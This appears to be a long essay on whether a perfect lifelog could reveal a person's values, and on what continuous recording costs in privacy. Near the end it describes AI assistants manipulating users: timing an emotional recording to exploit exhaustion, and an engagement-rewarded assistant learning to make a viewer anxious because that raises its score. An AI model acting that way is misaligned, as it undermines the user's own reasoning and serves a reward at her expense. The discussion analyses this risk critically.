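Real lifelogs have gaps, but suppose Ana is deciding whether to have a child and an observer has a complete record of her life up to tonight. It contains everything she has done and every state her body has been in, down to the activity of each brain cell. Would this record determine what she values about having a child?

The observer would still need a normative assumption to tell Ana's values from her mistakes. We can assume that her values are whatever she would stand by after careful reflection. Even then, several psychologists, philosophers and economists have argued that the observer would miss some values because they do not exist yet.

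Someone who trusts the record could reply that the value already exists as a disposition to respond in a certain way if something happens. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and Ana may already be disposed to choose to have a child if she thought it through. They could also say that the value does not exist yet but is predictable, like a toddler's adult height. Someone who doubts the record could answer that some values are more like promises. A friend may be certain that Ana will promise to babysit on Friday, but she has not promised until she makes the promise herself.

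### Preferences that a question creates

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24. The other offered 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the one with the bigger prize. Even among those who had chosen the bet with the smaller prize, 87% asked more for the one with the bigger prize.

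If people had a settled ranking of the bets, equivalent ways of asking for it, such as choosing and pricing, should give the same answer, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale always agree about which of two objects is heavier. But people gave opposite answers when choosing and pricing. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it.

Economists tried hard to eliminate these reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott designed a study to address 13 possible flaws, including the possibility that people behave oddly when psychologists run the experiment, and the reversals remained. They also occur when people consider more serious matters than chips. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive,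 only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme.

Preference reversals disappeared in market experiments where people repeated their decisions, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Ana can't practise having a first child, so she can't stabilise her preference that way. There is also evidence that constructed preferences don't last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that the shifts in preference that accompanied a decision had faded a week later, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment. People returned to a baseline, which a long record could detect.

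The best reply to Slovic is that a perfect record would include the dispositions behind both answers. It might show that Ana leans towards having a child when someone asks her to choose, and towards staying childless when someone asks what she would give up for each. An observer could know both facts but could not find a single ranking behind them, because there isn't one. Ana may still firmly value both family life and her freedom, without a fixed view of how much of one she would give up for the other.

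### Putting a value into words

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that finding words for a value partly changes it. His term "strong evaluation", which *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces to a 1976 essay, means judging some of one's own desires to be worthier than others. For example, Ana may notice that she wants a child partly out of love and partly out of fear of being left out, and judge only the love to be a good reason.

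Taylor begins by claiming that people often have a real but unclear sense of what matters. They can describe it wrongly, so they aren't simply making it up. But the description also affects what they later feel and do. Suppose Ana has been restless around her friends' babies for months. If she decides that this is envy, she will try to get over it, but if she decides that it is a longing to look after someone, she may start thinking about fostering. A record that ends before she puts the feeling into words cannot contain the value as she will later hold it.

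The observer could reply by predicting how Ana will come to describe her restlessness, since the record contains that bodily state, her vocabulary and her habits of thought. But the words may come from somebody else. One friend might suggest "envy" and another "longing", and Ana might come to find either description right. To predict which she will adopt, the observer would also need records of her friends. An interviewer or an AI system that offered her a description would also help form the value it was trying to record.

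### Experiences that change the person who judges

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows everything science could discover about colour, but she has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like.

Paul argues that someone who has never had a child is in Mary's position. Many people try to decide whether to become a parent by imagining what it would be like. To decide rationally in this way, they would have to give the experience at least an approximate value, which they can't do because they won't know what it is like until they have a child. Paul concludes that nobody can rationally choose in this way whether to have a first child.

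The philosopher Elizabeth Harman disagrees, arguing in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) that even a woman who cannot imagine parenthood can decide rationally by relying on what others report about its value. Ruth Chang, in *Transformative Choices* (2015), objects that the choice is mainly about whether to bring a child into one's life and into the world, and only partly about getting a good experience.

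Paul's argument concerns what Ana herself can know, and this is what matters most for the perfect record. Paul accepts that Mary, with a complete science, might know which brain states the sight of red would cause, and arguably which beliefs and desires would follow. Paul also accepts that if a perfect physical duplicate of Ana had a child and told Ana what value to put on having one, Ana could use that value in her decision. Paul fairly dismisses both cases as irrelevant to real people, but they suggest that an ideal observer could predict how Ana would value parenthood, even though Ana can't imagine it.

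Real observers have only group statistics, which do not replace Ana's own view. Paul cites studies in which parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average, though the findings are mixed. Paul argues that it would be strange for a woman who has always wanted a child to decide against having one solely because of such an average.

Parenthood may also replace a person's core preferences, which is a harder problem. Suppose the observer can predict exactly how Ana would rate each life, from 0 to 10, at three points in time.

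| | Life with a child | Life without a child |
|---|---|---|
| Ana tonight | 4 | 6 |
| Ana at 50, if she has a child | 9 | 3 |
| Ana at 50, if she does not | 4 | 8 |

Whatever Ana does, she will be glad she did it. The forecast is complete, but it doesn't show which row should count. Defining her values as what she would stand by after reflection doesn't help, because she might reflect carefully at each point and stand by a different answer. Chang replies that standard theories of rational choice can deal with such cases. The rule could be that Ana should follow her present preferences once she has taken her likely future ones into account, or that she should follow the ranking she would have if she knew every relevant fact about her life. Both rules are reasonable, but they can favour different choices, and no recording of Ana shows which one to use.

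### Working towards a value

Parenthood might change Ana's values without her trying. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, uses "aspiration" to mean trying to acquire a value one does not yet have. Suppose Ana finds small children dull but suspects she is missing something, so she spends her Saturdays looking after her nephew, hoping to see what it is.

Callard adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Ana's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If they don't follow, the change seems to be something that happens to her rather than something she does. Callard's solution is that whether Ana's present desires are on the right track depends on the values of the person she is trying to become. That later self does not exist yet, so the record would contain Ana's attempts but not the standard for judging them.

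Callard allows that the earlier self's desires and ideas may cause the later self in the ordinary way, so the observer could still try to forecast what Ana will come to value. Ana may also already hold some of that value. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants have only intellectual respect for what they pursue and no desire for it. If real learners usually enjoy some of what they are learning to value, a record could show that enjoyment early.

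Callard's argument applies better to systems that serve only a person's current preferences. Such a system would correctly detect that Ana is bored on Saturdays, but it would misidentify what she is trying to do and offer to cancel her plans.

### Committing to one option

Chang's own theory leaves more for Ana to settle. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. If they were equal, any small improvement to one would make it better. Suppose someone offers to pay for a part-time nanny if Ana has a child. If she still finds neither life better, the two lives were not equal to begin with.

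Chang argues that when options are on a par, the reasons the world supplies do not settle the choice. Ana can then commit herself to one of them, for example by embracing the idea of forming a bond with a child, and this commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. She cannot create decisive reasons at will. If having a child would make her suicidal, no commitment could outweigh that. If she drifts into parenthood because all her friends are having children, she has not made a commitment and so has not created a reason.

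If Chang is right, then until Ana commits there is no fact about which life she has most reason to choose, and predicting her commitment would not create one. A bank may be certain on Thursday that Ana will sign a mortgage on Friday, but on Thursday she owes it nothing. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Chang made a similar point in a 2025 talk, saying that machines can predict how we would commit, but that their values and ours will diverge if we never actually commit.

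In the Cherwell interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang compares such machines to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, city and spouse. Even if none of the choices is bad, the child becomes the person the parents wanted. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that developers instead design machines to recognise hard choices and leave those choices to people.

The main objection is that options may never be on a par. Ana may respond as she does in the nanny test because she doesn't know how good either life would be. If we cannot tell which of two sealed boxes contains more money, we still cannot tell after someone adds a pound to one of them. If ignorance explains why the nanny makes no difference, the gap comes from limited data, and better information could help. Chang argues that hard choices differ from uncertain ones because it is reasonable to flip a coin when we are uncertain,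 but not when choosing whether to become a parent. That is plausible, but someone who thinks one life is better for Ana could also explain why she should keep thinking rather than flip a coin.

Chang also accepts that people may be unaware of their commitments or even deny them. In one example, a man thinks of himself as a carefree bachelor but would give his life for the person he has lived with for decades. A long record could reveal this commitment before he admitted it. So Chang's theory limits what a record can contain only where the person has not yet committed.

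### What a community holds

Some of what matters to Ana's decision is not up to her. The people around her share a sense of what a good mother does, how soon she can go back to night shifts without seeming cold, and how much a grandmother should help. Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge.

Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues that most of what a brain does is extract knowledge from the groups around it. He compares a person to a thermometer, whose reading depends on the liquid it is in. On this view, a perfect record of Ana would show how her community had affected her, but not how its standards would change next year.

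He argues that people can acquire such knowledge only by taking part in social life. A community's standards are more than a list of rules, because members also know when breaking a rule is right. Children start to learn this in the family, long before they can read, and keep learning it in every group they join. The standards also change as members deal with one another, so he concludes that someone outside this process would at best have a description that soon went out of date.

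An obvious reply is to record everyone. Perfect records of the whole community would include every judgement its members had ever made, and a good model might learn from them to judge new cases as the members do. Collins's own research gives this reply some support. He holds that people who spend enough time in a group's conversations can pass as members when real members question them, even if they have never practised what the group does.

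Collins accepts that language models come much closer to human socialisation than earlier AI programs, which relied on hand-written rules. He objects that the models have no early upbringing in which to learn the difference between truth and lies, so developers have to add a moral sense afterwards. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it credited him with six books, but one apparently did not exist and two were other authors' books with altered titles. Such mistakes by an early chatbot are weak evidence about whether models can learn a community's standards. Collins himself suggests that better speech understanding and object recognition might one day give models the equivalent of an upbringing.

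More recent work in this tradition also points to missing information. Collins and Thorne's *Large language models and scientific discourse* compares how language models gather data with how gravitational-wave physicists decided to ignore a fringe paper. If such decisions depend on conversations among specialists, a model trained only on the published papers lacks the evidence, but recordings of the conversations might supply it. *More problems of large language models in comparison with human* (2026) sorts the models' failures into 13 kinds and attributes them mainly to the models' sources of information. If that is right, much of the gap between models and humans comes from limited data.

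But even perfect records of everyone would leave out standards that the community has not formed yet. Suppose Ana would be the first woman in her community to have a child alone, using donor sperm. Nobody knows how a decent neighbour should treat her, and people will work it out through invitations, gossip and awkward silences. An observer who kept recording could follow this as it happened. Other members would correct a participant's mistakes but not a silent observer's. This is a practical advantage of taking part, however, and Collins does not show that a silent observer could never catch up.

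### The argument from the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that AI lacked a body rather than a society. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people recognize what is relevant because their bodily needs and skills make some things stand out as important, not because they consult a store of facts. A computer without a body would therefore have no basis for facts to matter to it. Part of what a child means to Ana may lie in how she feels when her nephew falls asleep on her shoulder, and a written description would leave out much of that feeling.

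Dreyfus became notorious for predicting that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster. Collins explains that Dreyfus believed grandmasters see the board as a whole, while computers can only calculate moves. Computers won by calculating a little further ahead and estimating the strength of each position, and later systems taught themselves by playing millions of games. A machine can therefore match a human skill without acquiring it in the human way. But chess has complete rules and a clear winner, which make a machine's success measurable, and there is no comparable measure of whether Ana chose well.

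Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argued similarly in *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022) that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, because much of what people know is not in words. Collins, by contrast, thinks immersion in conversation can largely replace practice. Even if Dreyfus was right, his argument does not count against the perfect record, which includes every state of Ana's body. It might show that a machine without a body could not understand her feelings from the inside, but it would not rule out the machine identifying or predicting them.

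### Hayek's two stronger claims

Hayek argued in 1945 that knowledge is scattered among many people. In his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, he added that competition reveals facts that nobody would otherwise know. He compared competition to a race, which would be pointless if we knew the winner beforehand.

This applies to some of what Ana might want. Suppose no nursery in her city opens at night. Parents who work night shifts have never had to consider whether they would leave a sleeping child at a nursery, and many may have no view. If a night nursery opens, some parents will hate the idea, others will find that it makes a second child possible, and rival nurseries will try variations that nobody had thought of. Even a perfect record of every parent before the nursery opened would not include these reactions or variations.

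The observer could simulate the whole city, including the rival nurseries. An accurate enough simulation would reveal what competition was going to discover, but only by running the competition in another form. Hayek accepted that, if he was right, we can't test how well competition works in the cases that interest us most, because we don't know beforehand what there is to find. His argument is a good reason to keep trying things out, but it does not prove that the results are unpredictable in principle.

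In *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book about how the mind works, Hayek also argued that anything that classifies objects must have a more complex structure than the objects it classifies. Explaining something involves classifying it, so a mind can fully explain only things less complex than itself. It follows that no human mind can fully explain itself or another human mind.

The claim is open to doubt even for minds of equal complexity. Some programs can print their own complete code, so a system can contain a full description of its own design. Tracking all of its own states would be much harder, because the tracking would add new states to track.

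Hayek's premise rules out only explaining minds at least as complex as one's own, so the claim does not apply to an observer more complex than Ana. An AI system could in principle be complex enough to explain her mind, and even the minds of everyone who influences her decision, though that would require more complexity still. It also would not need to explain every detail of her mind to learn what she values. Hayek thought that we can often understand the principle on which something works when we cannot explain it in full.

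A difficulty returns if Ana consults the observer, because it then has to predict the effect of its own advice. Suppose she is so tired of being predictable that she will do the opposite of whatever it announces. Then no announcement can be correct, however complex the observer is. But it could still write down a correct prediction and not show it to her, so the difficulty limits only what it can truthfully tell her about her decision.

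### If the recording continued

The gaps that Taylor, Callard, Collins and Hayek's 1968 lecture point to would close if the observer kept recording Ana and everyone around her for another 20 years, as people found words, learned to value new things, revised their standards and tried out new ways to live. A record that stops tonight includes all of these values as they stand tonight, but it will go out of date. These arguments therefore show that a system that served Ana would have to keep asking her what she wants and keep learning from the people around her. Dreyfus's argument and the one in *The Sensory Order* do not establish a limit on what a sufficiently complex observer could learn from a perfect record.

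More recording could not close three of the gaps, even in principle. When Ana's answers depend on how someone asks, she has no single ranking for a recording to reveal. When having a child would change what she stands by, no recording can show which version of her should have the final say. And if Chang is right that some options are on a par, Ana's choice between such options has no best answer until she commits to one. A recording could capture that commitment once she had made it, but neither a recording nor a perfect forecast could make it for her.

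## What recording costs in privacy, and how it alters behaviour

An AI system would have to keep recording Ana and the people around her for years to keep up with her values. The recordings may expose Ana, as well as other people who never agreed to it. Someone may use them to infer things that nobody disclosed, and the company that holds them may use them for a purpose nobody agreed to. Recording can also change how people behave, which makes the record a less accurate guide to their values.

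### Footage from Meta's glasses

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a camera, microphones and an AI assistant that answers questions about what the wearer is looking at. According to CNA's *Dutch groups ask court to halt Meta smart glasses sales*, Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million smart glasses in 2025, about 80% of the world market.

In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers published an investigation based partly on interviews with workers at Sama, a Kenyan company that labelled footage for Meta. The workers described watching people change clothes, use the bathroom and engage in intimate activity (Hong, 2026, *‘Feeding the beast’*). Some recordings also showed financial information.

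Two buyers of the glasses sued Meta in a federal court in San Francisco that March. Their complaint, quoted in PetaPixel's *Meta Sued After Workers Watched Private Moments Recorded on AI Smart Glasses* (2026), alleges that Meta failed to disclose the human reviewers and that its safeguards for hiding people's identities were unreliable. More than 70 other wearers have made similar claims, according to MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026). Meta disputes the allegations, and said in an October 2026 Reuters story carried by the Cyprus Mail that it would contest the case and that it filters out identifying information.

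Meta told reporters that photos and videos stay on the wearer's device unless the wearer shares them, but that, to improve the product, contractors sometimes review what people share with its AI assistant. Someone who asks the assistant to read a menu shares the picture to find out what is on the menu. A contractor who reviews it later is using it for a different purpose, even if the terms of service allow this. The lawsuit alleges that Meta also trained AI models on the footage without adequate disclosure.

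Systems that learn values from video would probably need human reviewers too. For the tests of social norms, annotators watched the clips and judged what the person should do. A developer using video of Ana's home might need someone to judge whether she steadied her mother kindly or roughly. The moments that reveal most about her values may also be the ones she would least like a stranger to watch.

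### People who never agreed

In August 2026, the lawyers in the San Francisco case expanded it to include people who had never worn the glasses but had appeared in other people's recordings. They argue in the amended complaint that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded has not agreed to let strangers overseas inspect the recording, because nobody has told her this might happen.

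Many bystanders will not notice that smart glasses are recording them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warns in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that the glasses are hard to tell from ordinary eyewear. Some also have microphones that can pick up background conversations the wearer is not part of.

Meta points to a light that shows when its glasses are filming. Wearers cannot turn it off, and covering it disables the camera. But a lawyer for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, notes in EPIC's *Fast and Company* that the light is small and that not everyone knows what it means. Shivam (2026) adds in *AI wearables can listen and watch* that an indicator gives people notice but not a choice. For example, a passenger on a crowded bus may see the light but be unable to move away.

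Public reactions suggest that ordinary people, as well as lawyers, worry about bystanders' consent. *Smart Glasses*, a leaflet from Poland's privacy regulator (UODO), cites a French survey from January 2026 in which 67% of respondents considered smart glasses a threat to privacy. In *Black Mirror?*, Ma, Govers and colleagues (2026) studied reactions to the Looki L1, a wearable camera that automatically selects which moments to record and turns them into a searchable archive. They collected 5,053 social media comments in English and Chinese from the months after its launch, used software to group them by topic, and read a sample from each group.

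Commenters in both languages asked whether it was legal to record people without their consent, and some thought privacy was already lost. Others welcomed the camera as an aid for people with dementia. English-language commenters wrote more about hackers and about using recordings to win arguments with partners or friends, while Chinese-language commenters wrote more about employers and the state. The commenters chose to post about one product, so the study shows which worries exist but not how common they are.

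The comments about winning arguments point to a privacy risk from the person recording, separate from any risk from Meta or hackers. If Ana recorded every visit, her mother would have to live with knowing that Ana could replay anything she said.

### What movement gives away

Removing names and faces from recordings may not make them anonymous. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could identify 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a virtual reality game in which people slice flying blocks in time to music. The headset and hand controllers record the position of the player's head and hands. The researchers trained the model on five minutes of movement from each player, then tested it on movement from other sessions.

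| Movement the model received | Players it identified correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48% |
| 10 seconds | 73% |
| 100 seconds | 94% |

A random guess would be right about once in 55,000 attempts. Body measurements such as height and arm length accounted for 23% of the model's performance, and patterns of movement accounted for most of the rest.

These players were all doing the same thing, which made them easier to compare. Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024) studied a more ordinary activity in *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, using recordings of 183 people who met in virtual classrooms once a week for eight weeks. After training on the first six weeks, their model identified 49% of people from about five minutes of a later session and 78% from two later sessions of about 25 minutes each. Guessing would have identified about 0.5%.

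People became harder to recognise as the gap between recordings grew. The researchers estimated a score of 86% after one week and 74% after seven, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Because the decline was slow, they think identification could work over much longer periods. The way a person moves is also harder to change than a leaked password.

Movement can also reveal things that people have not disclosed. For *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Rack and colleagues, 2023), 1,006 Beat Saber players answered questions about themselves and let researchers use recordings of their games. For each of 50 attributes, the researchers divided players into two groups, such as older and younger, and trained a model to tell the groups apart by movement alone. The model did better than chance on 41 attributes. It was right 78% of the time about age, 69% about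 income, 64% about substance use and 58% about political orientation, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of these inferences are indirect. The way a person swings her arms shows her age, and older players may earn more, so arm movements could predict income without being directly related to it. For measurements such as height, the researchers also usually left out people near the middle, which made the task easier.

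The weaker inferences would mislead anyone who relied on them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 players use drugs, and a model is right about 64% of users and 64% of non-users. It will flag 64 users and 324 non-users, so about five out of six people it flags will be non-users. An employer or insurer who believed the model would therefore mostly harm people who don't use drugs.

Research on the privacy of movement data from headsets has grown quickly. Of the 134 papers that Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *SoK*, 100 had appeared since August 2022. They point out that others can get this data without stealing it, because apps need it to work and other users can see it in how an avatar moves.

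These findings matter for learning values because movements, such as how Ana steadies her mother's arm, seem to be the most useful signals for somatic tacit knowledge. The method for estimating average preferences from response times worked with anonymous answers. But a developer who pooled recordings of how thousands of people move could not promise the same anonymity just by deleting their names.

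### A dinner recorded to learn the host's values

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why a recording can violate someone's privacy even when it contains nothing secret. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy means information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, rather than that it stays secret or under their control. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's symptoms, but not the patient's employer.

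Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its subject, content, sender, recipient and the terms on which it is shared. Suppose Ana invites her colleague Tom to dinner with her mother and wears camera glasses so that an assistant can learn what she values as a host. During the meal, Tom mentions that he is looking for another job.

| | Ordinary dinner | Recorded dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | Tom | Tom |
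| What it contains | His plan to leave | His plan to leave, with his face, voice and exact words |
| Who sends it | Tom | Ana's glasses |
| Who receives it | Ana and her mother | The assistant, the company that runs it and perhaps its contractors |
| On what terms | In confidence between friends | Terms of service that Ana accepted |

Tom has lost privacy because four of the five elements have changed without his agreement, even though his plan is no longer a secret now that he has told two people. The assistant is meant to learn only about Ana, but it cannot learn how she treats her guests without recording what they tell her.

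Nissenbaum thinks a new flow of information can be acceptable. Existing norms count in favour of the old flow, but we should also ask whether the new one better serves the purposes of the setting. If Ana's mother often fell, a camera that called for help might serve the purposes of a family home, particularly if she had agreed to it. A dinner party depends on guests speaking freely, and recording it makes this harder.

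The theory is less helpful where norms are changing. If everyone gets used to cameras at dinner, Tom's expectation of confidentiality may come to seem old-fashioned, and some commenters on the Looki camera had already given up on privacy. People can still use Nissenbaum's question about purposes to object to the new norm, but those who disagree about what a dinner is for will also disagree about the answer.

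Recording guests to teach the assistant what Ana values as a host would also go against one of those values. She thinks a good host is discreet, which is why she never mentions money in front of her mother.

### Behaviour under observation

If Tom noticed the glasses, he might not mention the job. The EDPB warns that people who think someone may be recording them could act less spontaneously and conform to what seems socially acceptable. This is a concern rather than a finding, but researchers have observed similar changes elsewhere.

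In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the analysis, after newspapers revealed the extent of the US government's internet surveillance in June 2013. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so the drop suggests that people avoided a harmless activity because of how it might look. But this was not a randomised experiment, and changes in the news could also have reduced interest in terrorism.

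A Finnish experiment came closer to continuous recording of daily life. Oulasvirta and colleagues (2012), in *Long-Term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, put cameras and microphones in the homes of ten volunteer households and logged their computer and phone use. Over six months, people grew accustomed to the surveillance, even when they disliked it, but they still changed what they did to keep some things private. Ten volunteer households are unlikely to be typical, and people with stronger objections would not have signed up.

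Measuring an activity can change it even when nobody else is watching. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin reported six experiments on activities such as colouring, walking and reading. People who could see how much they had done tended to do more but enjoy it less, and they could also become less inclined to continue. Etkin argues that a count draws attention to output, which makes a pleasant activity feel like work.

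If recording changes how people behave, it could mislead a system that infers values from behaviour. Suppose Ana's wristband starts counting her visits to her mother, and she goes from four a month to six while enjoying each one less. The system would infer that she values the visits more. If she later took off the wristband and went only three times a month, it might infer that she had stopped caring, when in fact the counting had spoiled her enjoyment of the visits.

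Recording can bring a person's behaviour closer to their values or move it further away. Suppose Ana snaps at her mother on 20 visits out of 100 when nobody is recording, but on only five out of 100 when she wears the wristband. The recorded visits misrepresent how she usually behaves, but they better reflect how she wants to behave. Ana and her mother also tease each other, which they both enjoy but which might look unkind on film. If Ana stopped teasing her mother whenever the wristband was on, the record would reflect what she thinks strangers approve of rather than anything she values.

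A developer could learn how recording changes behaviour during visits only by recording some visits in secret. The distortion is a limit of data, because hidden cameras would show how Ana behaves when she thinks she is alone, but she has not agreed to those recordings. Once people learned that secret recording was possible, they might also become guarded everywhere. The groups asking a Dutch court to halt sales of Meta's glasses make a similar argument, that the glasses force people to worry constantly in public places.

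### What the law covers in December 2026

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude inferences from written text. The Act does not count physical states such as pain and tiredness as emotions. Ana's hospital therefore could not use a camera to judge whether she resented her patients, but this ban would not stop it from checking whether she was too tired to work safely. The ban also does not apply at her mother's table, because it covers only work and education.

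At least four US states have passed laws that protect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity. The laws differ in ways that matter for inferring people's preferences from such data.

| State | What the law covers |
|---|---|
| Colorado | Data from the brain and the rest of the nervous system, if someone uses it or intends to use it to identify people |
| California | Data from the brain and the rest of the nervous system, but not information inferred from other kinds of data |
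| Montana | Data from neurotechnology, added to a law on genetic privacy |
| Connecticut | Data from the central nervous system only, since July 2026 |

In California, an EEG reading of Ana's satisfaction with a picture would count as neural data, but the same conclusion drawn from her face would not, although it could reveal just as much. In Colorado, even the EEG reading might fall outside the definition if nobody intended to use it to identify her.

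UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. The recommendation is not binding. It is broader than the state laws because it also covers some data from outside the nervous system that can reveal mental states.

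The main European law covering video and sound is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It exempts people who record for purely personal or household purposes, so it might not apply to Ana if she showed the video of the dinner only to a friend. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), it would apply if she posted the video publicly, and it still applies to companies that supply the device or its AI services even when the wearer is exempt. The EDPB also says that consent a company obtains after the recording is not valid, and that AI training would be particularly hard to justify without consent because bystanders would not reasonably expect it, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026).

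In the Dutch case, heard on 26 November, consumer and digital rights groups want Meta to prevent secret recording and stop training AI on the footage. Meta's lawyer denied that the company breaks European law in this way and argued that it cannot be responsible for every deliberate misuse. CNA reported that the court would probably rule in mid-December.

### Local processing, deletion and consent by purpose

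With on-device processing, the glasses, watch or phone analyses a recording itself instead of sending it to a company's servers. The latest Apple Watch does this for a feature that shows the wearer the last 15 seconds of speech as text. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told journalists in December 2025 that most people would not want a device that watches their whole life to run on a cloud server. He added that on-device processing might take a couple of years longer.

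Local processing would keep contractors from seeing Ana's bathroom. It would not protect Tom from Ana, who would still have the recording, or either of them from a thief who unlocked the device. A local model could also still make undisclosed inferences. In the interview studies, learning from other people's records improved predictions about individuals. Local processing would make that learning harder unless the devices shared what they had learned.

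Deletion limits how long a recording can do harm. Apple deletes its watch's conversation summaries after seven days unless the wearer saves them. But as Shivam points out, deleting the sound does not delete a transcript or summary made from it, and these can still contain Tom's words. Deletion also does not remove what a model has already learned. And it conflicts with the main reason for keeping a lifelog, because seven days of recordings cannot show that Ana regretted her third glass of wine on 40 of 45 occasions.

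Consent by purpose means asking people separately about each use of their data. Dhananjay Yadav, who co-founded the wearables company NeoSapien, told Shivam that someone might accept a transcript of a meeting but refuse to let an AI system analyse their emotions or train on their words. This approach directly addresses the reuse of data for another purpose, if the company keeps its promises. It works less well for learning values, because almost any analysis of Ana's life could count as "learning what matters to her". She also cannot refuse an inference she has not thought of, and few people would guess that a game about slicing blocks could reveal anything about their income.

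| | Exposure of the wearer | Exposure of bystanders | Undisclosed inferences | Use for another purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-device processing | Remains if someone gets into the device | Remains, because the wearer has the recording | Remains | Much harder for the company, but not for the wearer |
| Deletion | Remains until deletion, and afterwards in any transcript | Remains until deletion, and afterwards in any transcript | Remains if anyone keeps the inference | Remains in models already trained |
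| Consent by purpose | Remains if agreed recordings leak | Remains for anyone the wearer does not ask | Remains if the agreed purpose is broad | Prevented if the company keeps its promises |

Bystanders need protection that does not depend on the wearer. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a system in which the glasses mask other people before any app can store or send the images, and keep an encrypted copy that can be restored with consent. It also explains that hiding faces is not enough because software can recognise people by their clothes, build and walk. Replacing Tom with a figure that moved exactly as he does might still identify him, but changing his movements would remove some of what the assistant needed to see, such as whether he flinched at something Ana said.

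Ana could avoid much of this by taking off the glasses and answering questions about the dinner the next day. She would still be telling the assistant about Tom, but she could leave out his plan to change jobs, as a discreet friend would. The company would not receive anything she left out, and her guests could talk freely during the dinner.

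## When the system that reads values can also change them

A recorder can change how Ana behaves just by being there. An assistant that acts on the recordings has more influence, because it chooses what to show her, what to remind her of and when to speak. If its developers reward it for her reactions, it may learn to change what she wants, even if nobody intended it to.

### Persuasion, manipulation and reflection

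Suppose a care-home company pays to have Ana's assistant recommend its homes for her mother. The assistant could show Ana inspection reports and staffing figures. It could also wait until her wristband shows that she is exhausted after a night shift, then play a recording of her mother falling. An assistant with no stake in the answer might ask Ana what her mother would miss most about living at home, and leave Ana to think about it.

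*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its goal, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. By these definitions, the inspection reports are rational persuasion if the company's interest is clear, and the recording of the fall is manipulation. The question about Ana's mother is barely persuasion, because it does not aim at a particular answer, although the choice of question could still steer Ana.

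Akbulut and colleagues also hold that manipulation wrongs people even if it leaves them no worse off. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes accounts on which manipulation bypasses reason, tricks people, or puts pressure on them that falls short of coercion. Each account has trouble with some cases. Nagging is neither hidden nor deceptive, but most people would call it manipulative. Dressing up for an interview influences people without giving them much of a reason, but it seems innocent. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. That definition fits the recording of the fall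 well, since Ana would not know that her exhaustion had prompted it.

An AI system can manipulate people even if nobody designed it to. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain that a system can learn manipulative behaviour from human writing, or from training that rewards clicks, viewing time or approval. They expect such incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

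### How a score can reward changing someone

Suppose an assistant chooses what Ana watches for three evenings, and its developers reward it for how strongly she responds, as measured by her wristband. She likes slow documentaries, which score 2 points an evening. Alarming clips about local crime score only 1 on the first evening, because she finds them unpleasant. But they leave her anxious and keen to know more, so they score 4 on each of the next two evenings. The assistant earns 6 points in total if it serves her present taste, but 9 if it changes her taste and then serves the new one.

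The assistant can learn this without a concept of taste, by trying both sequences on enough people and repeating the one that scores higher.

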